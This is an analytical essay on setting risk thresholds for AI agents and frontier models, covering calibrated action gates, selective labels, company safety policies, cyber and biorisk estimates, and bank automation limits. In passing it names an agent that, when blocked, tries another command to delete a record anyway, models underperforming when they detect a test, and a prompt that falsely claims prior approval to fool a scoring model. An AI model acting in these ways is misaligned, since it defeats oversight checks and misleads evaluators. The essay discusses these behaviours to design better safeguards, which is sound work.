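Finally, future cases have to resemble past ones. Suppose merged accounts, where the agent makes most of its mistakes, grow from one deletion in 20 to one in five. The firm can correct for this by giving each past merged-account deletion four times its original weight and reducing the weight of the others. Feng and colleagues propose the same correction for when the mix of apps people use changes. After reweighting, the firm's 400 deletions would be only about as informative as 271 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a kind of account that the firm has never labelled.

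Attackers can deliberately make future cases differ from the labelled ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes an attack in which a prompt falsely claims that somebody has already approved an action, to make the action look safe to the scoring model. The paper concludes that calibration alone isn't a security boundary.

### ToolChain-CRC and drift

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, try to deal with both dependent steps and gradual change, or drift. They treat a whole run as one case, so the steps within it can depend on each other in any way. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

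1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the scores of its T steps. Three steps with scores of 0.1 give a run score of about 0.27. Scoring only the final answer can miss earlier errors, such as a plausible answer based on the wrong document.

To handle drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. It also calculates how many equally weighted runs would provide as much information as the weighted ones, and adds a margin that grows as current runs become less like the old ones. An alarm can stop a run before it finishes.

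Opoku and Banahene tested ToolChain-CRC on an agent that retrieved passages from a public collection of texts and used a simple counting tool. The limit on loss was 8%. Halfway through the test, they made the tasks harder. After the change, the loss was 35.5% for a gate calibrated on final answers, 22.9% for one calibrated on whole runs without adjusting for drift, and 5.5% for ToolChain-CRC.

ToolChain-CRC stayed within the limit mainly by stopping 86% of the tasks. The paper defines the loss as a share of all tasks, including those the gate stopped. If the reported loss of 5.5% follows that definition, about 40% of the runs the gate accepted failed. That might be tolerable if the firm cares about the total number of failures, but not if users assume that an accepted answer is reliable.

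The proof also weakens when drift is severe. It assumes that similar runs carry similar risks, and the operator must estimate how far this holds. In another test, the estimated margin for drift was about 68 percentage points, against a limit of 8%. The observed loss was only 0.3%, but the gate had stopped 98% of the runs. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning that the old data no longer supports the threshold, and advise operators to collect new cases or send more work to people.

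### Blocked actions have no outcome

When a gate refuses a deletion, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have been wrong, just as nobody finds out whether a satellite that moved out of the way would have been hit. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where the outcomes a court can observe depend on its earlier decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

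The missing outcomes make it harder to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. Under a stricter threshold, the firm would run only some of the deletions it runs now, so it can calculate the loss from its records. A looser threshold would also let through deletions the gate now stops, and the firm doesn't know how those would have turned out. A threshold that starts too strict can therefore stay that way for years.

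*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that updating the score just once using only the accepted cases can, in the worst case, produce a model as far from the correct one as the range of possible models allows. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. They give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones, but a gate with a fixed threshold may never accept any such cases.

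One remedy is to let a random sample of blocked actions run. To use such samples without bias, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, select each case for labelling with a known probability and divide its observed loss by that probability. The loss from a case with a 1 in 20 chance of selection therefore counts 20 times.

Suppose the gate stops 1,000 deletions a year, of which 10% would have been wrong. If the firm lets a random 50 of them run, it should expect about five mistakes. These would cost about $2,500 with backups and $50,000 without, so the firm should sample only deletions that it can undo. The estimate would also be rough. The true number of mistakes among the 1,000 would be 100, but the firm could easily see three or seven in its sample by chance and estimate 60 or 140.

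*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) examines how long to keep accepting cases in order to learn from them. In its simplified setting, where all cases look alike, the best policy is to keep accepting them until the evidence falls below a threshold and then stop.

Expert review is safer when a mistake would be permanent. Reviewing all 1,000 blocked deletions would cost $20,000, and the firm would learn what the reviewers thought rather than what would have happened. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert judgements as labels where experts consistently agree. They tested this in simulations modelled on child-welfare hotlines, where outcomes are available only for the reports that staff decide to investigate. The approach did best in every case except one in which it was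 expected to fail. Experts can agree and still be wrong if they share a blind spot, so the firm should compare their judgements with real outcomes wherever it has both.

The firm can also learn from differences between reviewers. If it assigns deletions at random to strict and lenient reviewers, the lenient ones will approve some that the strict ones would have refused, and the firm will see how those turn out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea, though in some cases the data give only a range for the missing outcomes. The firm still won't see outcomes for deletions that every reviewer refuses.

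The firm also has to track what an agent does after a block. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) points out that a block can redirect the agent's next steps, so the gate's decision isn't the final outcome. An agent that can't delete a record with one command may try another. If the firm logged only the first attempt, it would count the block as a success even if the second command deleted the record.

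### Checking the threshold continuously

A 95% guarantee from a single check no longer holds when the check is repeated. Suppose a threshold's true error rate is just above the limit, and a firm tests it on fresh data every month. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the threshold, the firm has a 46% chance of approving it at least once within a year. Hultberg and colleagues prove a similar result for a threshold that an operator keeps recalculating as data accumulates. They show that with the usual corrections for a single check, the error rate will almost certainly exceed the limit again and again.

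Xu and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is below 0.2%. The payouts are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the rate is 0.2% or more. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The firm can therefore check the total after every deletion and, as soon as it reaches $20, claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%.

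The number of clean deletions needed depends on the size of the bets. If the gambler always stakes half of the total, each correct deletion multiplies the total by about 1.001 and each wrong one cuts it roughly in half. Reaching $20 then takes about 3,000 clean deletions, twice as many as for a single check, and each mistake adds about 690 more. Staking nearly everything would reduce the number to about 1,500, but the first mistake would wipe out almost all the evidence. Hultberg and colleagues' formula, which doesn't use bets, would need about 3,600 clean cases.

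Changes to the AI model while the gate is in use create further difficulties. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that updates its medical question-answering model every week and allows errors in no more than 5% of the answers it releases. Their method runs a betting test for each candidate threshold and uses the loosest threshold that has passed. It guarantees an error rate of no more than 5% plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. Withheld answers don't reduce the margin, so it shrinks more slowly when the gate is very cautious. The method also relies on an automatic checker to label every answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the checker misses.

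### Rules for revising the threshold

The firm should decide, before it sees the results, how it will revise the threshold. Otherwise, a manager who wants fewer reviews can keep trying different tests, time periods and definitions of a mistake until one supports a looser threshold.

Before loosening the threshold, the firm could require the betting test for the new threshold to reach $20, using outcomes from a random sample of the deletions that the gate now stops. To decide when to tighten the threshold, it could run a second bet that the loss is above the limit, and tighten when that bet reaches $20. If the loss is within the limit, the chance that the second bet ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

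The firm also needs a rule for changes to the agent, its permissions or the kinds of record it handles. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold again when monitored errors leave a preset range. In one example they cite, a gate that checked AI-generated answers worked poorly on new sources of data but recovered after 100 to 200 newly labelled cases. That many cases may be enough to repair a score, but not to certify a strict limit. Even 200 clean cases support an average guarantee of only about 0.5%. Until the firm has more labelled cases, it should review every deletion of the new kind that it couldn't undo.

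Lowering the threshold never increases missed harms, so managers can do it at any time, even on a hunch, without invalidating a limit on harm per proposed deletion.

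## How are thresholds set for AI capabilities that have caused little recorded harm?

The firm in the deletion example can label a few hundred deletions and use the results to set its threshold. This doesn't work for deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen. Developers instead test what the model can do. They then have to decide which result means the danger is too great, with almost no recorded harm to check that decision against.

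### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, like the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as carrying out a cyber attack without human help, that obliges its developer to add safeguards. Other dangerous industries commonly compare an estimate of risk directly with a risk threshold. When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at AI developers, they found capability thresholds but no clear statement of how much risk any company would accept. They recommend using both kinds, in three steps:

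1. Choose a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
3. Make that capability the threshold, and base release decisions mainly on tests of it.

The first step requires a company to set a limit on acceptable harm before it knows how its model will score, so the limit is harder to adjust later to suit a release date. The company can also replace one safeguard with a better one, since the limit applies to the harm and not to a particular safeguard.

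Most of the objections concern the second step. AI risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They add that regulators, rather than companies, have the best claim to choose the limit.

Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because capabilities are easier to measure than risks, as the Frontier Model Forum argued. An outsider can repeat a capability test, but a risk estimate depends on facts that no developer controls, such as how many people want to attack a hospital's computers and how well the hospital defends them. However, a capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. Without the second step, a threshold such as "can carry out a cyber attack" could correspond to almost any amount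 of harm.

Dangerous AI systems would have no gate while developers waited for a reliable risk model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data is limited. This makes sense when a false alarm causes a few weeks of delay and a missed harm could kill thousands of people. But a rough threshold can outlast the reasons for it, as the toxicologists' factor of 100 did, so a developer that adopts one should also set a date for reconsidering it.

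### Company policies and laws

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading developers word their thresholds. Where a company has two thresholds, the table paraphrases the lower one, except in OpenAI's entry for AI research, which paraphrases the upper one.

| Danger | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (April 2026) |
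|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Biological weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon |
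| AI research | Delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Doubles the rate of progress |

Google DeepMind's first two thresholds refer to expected harm but give no figure for "severe", while OpenAI's describe abilities. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic listed cyber attacks as a danger that might need a threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crossed the company's cyber threshold, and OpenAI added safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but the result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy.

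A company can also change what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to halting development of a model that crossed certain limits. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment for cases where a competitor has already released a similar model, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic cited the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

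Vague wording gives a company more discretion. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave the significant help described in its upper threshold for biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The company concluded that the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. That judgement may be right, but a threshold provides little protection if the company that set it can reinterpret it after the test.

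Three sets of rules now require developers to have thresholds, and all three largely let developers choose the values. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and developers must justify their tiers and allow a safety margin.

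California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses a similar definition. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's.

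The American laws contain only half of a risk threshold as Koessler defines it, because they specify how large a harm must be but set no limit on its likelihood. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for falling short of a common standard. The incident reports may be more useful in the long run, since they could provide some of the data that risk models lack.

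### A dollar figure for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing risk model for cyber attacks. For each kind of attack,

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success.

They divide the world's cybercrime into ten kinds. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and a loss of $4 million per successful attack, which gives $100 billion in yearly damage. They chose the numbers so that the total for all ten kinds matches a published estimate of $500 billion a year, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

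They then estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For attacks on large companies, they assume 10% more attempts and a 60% chance that each new attempt succeeds:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The added harm across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. To bring it below $1 billion, the developer would have to restrict access enough to cut the harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This target scales with the baseline, as does everything else in the model.

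| Baseline damage a year | Added harm, public access | Exposure that keeps it under $1 billion | Added harm, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | $0.06 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% | $0.63 billion |

The figure for public access exceeds $1 billion in every row and the figure for vetted access stays below it, so the uncertain baseline doesn't change either verdict. The last column, however, depends on the assumption that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from low-skilled attackers and 91% from the most capable ones. Nobody has measured either percentage, and Anterola and his co-authors present them as targets for an audit.

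The $1 billion limit also has a weak basis. SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Nearly three quarters of it comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Defenders can also make the most use of AI against these crimes, but the model leaves out defensive use. If better defence cancelled 75% of these crimes' share, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the exposure target would rise to about 3.3%.

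The link between the test and the harm is even weaker. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, and one that completes it six times in ten adds $67.9 billion. If the tolerance were $1 billion, the capability threshold would have to be far below the first completed attack. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless put their lowest threshold at the first completed attack, and say that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Their reason is that no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack. So they chose the threshold themselves, whereas Koessler's second step would require deriving it from the risk model.

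### A trigger that one success sets off

For the simulated attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a copy of a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. Results on it rose quickly over 20 months.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
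| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first report | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later evaluation | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The increase from three to six between the last two rows may be chance, because two sets of ten attempts by the same model could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

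To avoid depending on one lucky attempt, Anterola and his co-authors require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. They calculate the bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of successes. But this is the same as requiring at least one success, so one lucky attempt is still enough. The bound is zero when there are no successes, and a single success raises it above zero however many attempts failed, because a model that could never succeed would not have succeeded once.

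This makes the gate stricter as testers run more attempts. If a model's true completion rate is 2%, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% in 100.

The proposal requires the number of attempts to be fixed in advance, which makes models comparable. But whoever picks that number decides how strict the gate is. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards will prefer fewer attempts, just as a chemical manufacturer gains from a small animal study under the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

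A threshold above zero works better because more testing reduces both false alarms and misses. Suppose the gate acts when the data show, at 95% confidence, that the completion rate is above 5%. That takes three successes in 10 attempts or 10 in 100. A model with a true rate of 2% would almost never trigger the gate, while one with a true rate of 20% would trigger it 32% of the time with 10 attempts and more than 99% of the time with 100. The drawback is that somebody has to justify the 5%, which is why Anterola and colleagues preferred zero. The gate also would not have acted on GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of 10 attempts.

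If a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, the burden of proof should be reversed, with safeguards required until the data show that the success rate is below 5%. Showing this would take 59 attempts without a success. Ten failures rule out only rates above 26%, and fifteen rule out only rates above 18%, though the paper lists the older models' rates as below 5%. The failures alone don't establish that figure, but the step counts suggest that these models were far from finishing, which is a reason to believe it.

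Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at the standard budget might succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens. The proposed rule therefore fixes the budget at 100 million tokens, which again makes results comparable but doesn't show what a determined attacker could do.

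Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. AI systems have already passed the first threshold for open-source software. One system, TitanCA, found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

### Why biology has no number

The formula for cyber attacks also works in principle for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. The chance of success is the product of the chances at six stages: planning, obtaining the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. The overall chance therefore can't exceed the chance at the least likely stage. If planning succeeds half the time and preparation 1% of the time, a model that makes planning certain doubles the overall chance, but it still can't exceed 1%.

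Anterola and colleagues don't put numbers into this formula because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed any of its three quantities: the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the typical loss. Researchers can use records of real breaches to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but they have no comparable data that could show an estimate for biological attacks was wrong.

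Tests of models don't make up for the lack of data on harm either, because each test covers only some of the steps to causing harm. On a test of practical virology problems, the best models score about 52%, against about 22% for human experts. That is a large advantage at steps where knowledge is the obstacle. But in a 2024 trial at RAND, a research institute, attack plans that teams wrote with AI did not differ significantly from plans they wrote with only the internet.

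Anthropic's trials come closer to testing the whole path. They measured how much a model improved people's laboratory plans. The improvement was 1.82-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold level that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic used small samples and gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Models may also perform below their ability when they detect a test.

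The physical stages now offer some protection, but it may not last. Laboratory robots and protein-design software are reducing the human skill needed to obtain and prepare an agent. There may also be several ways through a difficult stage. If two independent routes each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 2%.

Anterola and his co-authors describe the threshold they would set if they had the data, rather than giving a number. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The gate would trigger if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset increase, perhaps twofold, as long as the increase came from the stages that are now hardest. With a twofold limit, a 10% chance of exceeding it would be enough to trigger the gate. This would still not be a full risk threshold,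 because doubling a chance of 1 in a million adds far less risk than doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

Developers have added safeguards without having measured the risk. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its lower threshold. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its threshold. When the evidence is this thin, the decision depends mostly on whether safety or danger has to be proven. Requiring proof of safety leads to early safeguards and some false alarms, while safeguards that depend on proof of danger could be delayed until an attack happens.

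### How good are expert estimates?

Structured methods for questioning experts are designed to make them less overconfident and less likely to defer to the most senior person in the room.

- In a **Delphi** study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds.
- The **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert makes a private estimate, compares it with the others', discusses the differences and makes a second private estimate. The organizers average the second set.
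- **Cooke's method**, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, also asks questions to which the organizers know the answers. Experts give a range for each. Those whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should get more weight on the questions that matter.

Some evidence supports all three methods. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, found that experts' standing among their peers poorly predicted how well they answered, which supports the IDEA protocol's use of broad groups and equal weights.

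Colson and Cooke (2017) tested Cooke's weighting in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, using 33 professional studies. They set aside some of the questions with known answers, calculated weights from the rest and checked the predictions against the ones set aside. Weighting experts by tested accuracy beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy with precision. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were somewhat less reliable than those from equal weighting. For 227 of the 320 individual experts, a standard statistical test would reject the claim that their ranges were well calibrated.

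These results come mostly from fields with known answers, such as engineering and public health. Forecasts about AI have done worse on at least one important question. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but later testing showed that a model released in April 2025 already had, so their forecast was wrong by at least five years. Nobody can check whether the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates are accurate.

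Estimates and tests can also disagree. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues used the 60% chance of success from AISI's simulated network. They also multiplied stage-by-stage estimates from an earlier ransomware study, which gave 8.4%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the simulation starts with the attacker already inside the network, while the estimates cover a break-in at a real company. Using 8.4% would cut the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The total falls proportionally much less than the chance of success because most of it comes from other crimes.

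Cooke's approach could still help with biology if organizers ask questions that will soon have answers, such as the results of laboratory trials already under way. Experts who predict those results well deserve somewhat more trust on how a weapon would be prepared or delivered, though an attack may depend on skills that the trials don't cover.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research covers a capability that could make every other danger worse, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare defences against it. In spring 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said it would tighten security if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or speed up AI development too much. By April 2026 the second condition was that the rate of progress had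 doubled and that automating research had plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. Researchers working twice as fast wouldn't double the rate of progress, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

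OpenAI's upper threshold for AI research is a fivefold speed-up for several months. Anterola and colleagues take "several" to mean three, and show that the two policies then imply the same extra progress:

(2 − 1) × 1 year = (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year's worth.

They propose the fivefold version as a minimum for every company, and measure progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which is below the fivefold threshold.

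The equivalence holds only if the speed-up lasts exactly as long as each policy assumes. A company that doubled its rate of progress for five years would gain five extra years of progress but never cross a fivefold threshold. Seven months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold at a speed too low to meet the proposed minimum.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After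 weighing other evidence, METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

Progress almost certainly sped up, given the interval, but the interval includes values above and below two. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the earlier rate was too high a baseline, and the true speed-up was larger than 1.9.

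In a risk report published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but the decision was close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public version understated the speed-up. No realistic measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer that waits for a clear result will usually act late.

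In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require speeding up research labour about four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Comparing these figures gives only limited evidence that the threshold was crossed, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) had objected to a staff survey partly for the second reason in its review of Anthropic's February report.

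On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. As Zinner explains, benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a gate based only on past scores is triggered after the speed-up has begun. A forecast can trigger the gate in time, much as an amber light in fracking comes before the tremor regulators want to prevent.

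The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. The filing doesn't name the models Anthropic has in mind or give the size or timing of the speed-up it expects. Self-serving optimism is an unlikely explanation in this case, because the forecast led Anthropic to a stricter conclusion than its observations did. But another developer could use a forecast that outsiders can't check to conclude that it was safely below its threshold. Developers could reduce that problem by giving their forecasts to an outside evaluator before the results arrive, so that someone can score them later.

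In its policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do at this threshold, including recording critical development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November the company postponed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standard it requires before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

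## How should a threshold's sensitivity be reported?

Outsiders couldn't judge Anthropic's forecast because they couldn't see the evidence for it. Besides the evidence, readers need to know which of the numbers behind a threshold were measured, which were chosen, and how far each could move before the decision changed. The bank protocol by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander is a good test case because anyone can redo the calculations using the formulas, weights and worked examples they published in July 2026.

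### The Santander protocol

The protocol applies its four risk gates and combined limit only if handing the job to AI is expected to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then runs these five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one the job fails.

| Check | Limit | Result if the job reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost know-how | 0.70 | People keep the job |
| Lost resilience | 0.70 | People keep the job |
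| Exposure to regulators | 0.70 | AI does the job under human supervision |
| Lost public trust | 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Weighted average of all four | 0.60 | AI does the job under human supervision |

Each risk score is a weighted sum of three parts, and each part runs from 0 to 1. Exposure to regulators, for example, is

0.4 × consequences for customers + 0.4 × legal oversight + 0.2 × cost of bringing people back.

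Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe the gate thresholds as "derived from three converging sources": financial regulation, the difficulty of reversing some losses, and a robustness analysis of four example jobs. In their list of limitations, they instead write that the lab set all its numbers by internal consensus and that these were "not optimised against ground-truth data".

The second account is more accurate. European law requires human oversight of credit scoring, but it doesn't use an index on which 0.70 could be the limit. If a loss is hard to reverse, that is a reason to set a strict threshold, but it doesn't determine the value. The paper places 0.70 at the point beyond which past recovery programmes have failed, but the two books it cites for this appeared in 1995 and 2010, long before the index existed. A robustness analysis can't supply the value either, because it starts from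 an already chosen threshold.

The paper is more open about its weights, which it calls a governance choice. The thresholds should carry the same label.

### A robustness test that was easy to pass

To test the thresholds, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues calculated how far each deciding limit could rise before the outcome changed.

| Job | Deciding check | Score | Limit | Rise that changes the outcome |
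|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | Weighted average | 0.10 | 0.60 | None |
| Incident triage | Resilience | 0.82 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Coaching managers | Public trust | 0.83 | 0.70 | 19% |
| Architecture review | Know-how | 0.80 | 0.70 | 14% |

The arithmetic is correct, but every gate score the four jobs received was either 0.32 or lower, or 0.80 or higher. Any threshold from 0.33 to 0.80 would have produced the same four outcomes, so the examples can't show that 0.70 is better than 0.40.

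They provide even less support for the limit of 0.60 on the weighted average. The paper says the lab calibrated this limit on the same four jobs, but only invoice entry reaches the final check, and it scores 0.10. Any limit above 0.10 would have let it through.

The paper also scores a loan-approval job on two of the risks. This job is closer to the limits, but the paper leaves it out of the sensitivity table.

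| Risk | Score | Change in the threshold that flips the result | Change in the weights that flips the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.61 | A 13% cut | None |
| Exposure to regulators | 0.85 | A 21% rise | Reversal cost counts for more than 46% |

Cutting the resilience gate by 13%, to 0.60, would change the outcome, even though the cut is smaller than the 14% shift the paper cites as evidence of robustness. At present, the job of approving loans passes the resilience gate and fails the regulatory one, so AI would do it under human supervision. With the lower resilience gate, people would keep the job.

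Changing the weights can't have the same effect on resilience, because the three parts of that score are 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60, and no weighted average of them can exceed 0.64. The parts of the regulatory score differ much more, at 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40. If reversal cost has weight w and the other two parts share the rest equally, the score is

(1 − w) × (1.00 + 0.913)/2 + 0.40w,

which falls below 0.70 once w passes about 0.46. That is more than twice the lab's weight of 0.2, so the result is fairly secure. The calculation also reveals a weakness of averaging. With a high enough w, a job for which the law already requires human oversight would pass the regulatory gate because bringing people back would be cheap.

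### Flip points

The 13% cut and the weight of 0.46 are flip points. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on public spending, calls them switching values and requires officials to calculate them for any option they prefer.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with benefits of £3,540,000, running costs of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2,000,000. The project stops being worthwhile when the investment exceeds

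£3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000,

which is 29% more than planned. The same figures imply that equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect.

Whether the investment is the greater danger, as it appears to be, depends on how much each cost could change. If the builder has signed a fixed-price contract, the investment may hardly change, while a shortage could triple the price of equipment. A flip point is therefore useful only when reported with a plausible range for the cost. The Santander table lacks such a range, so a reader can't tell whether a margin of 14% is large or small.

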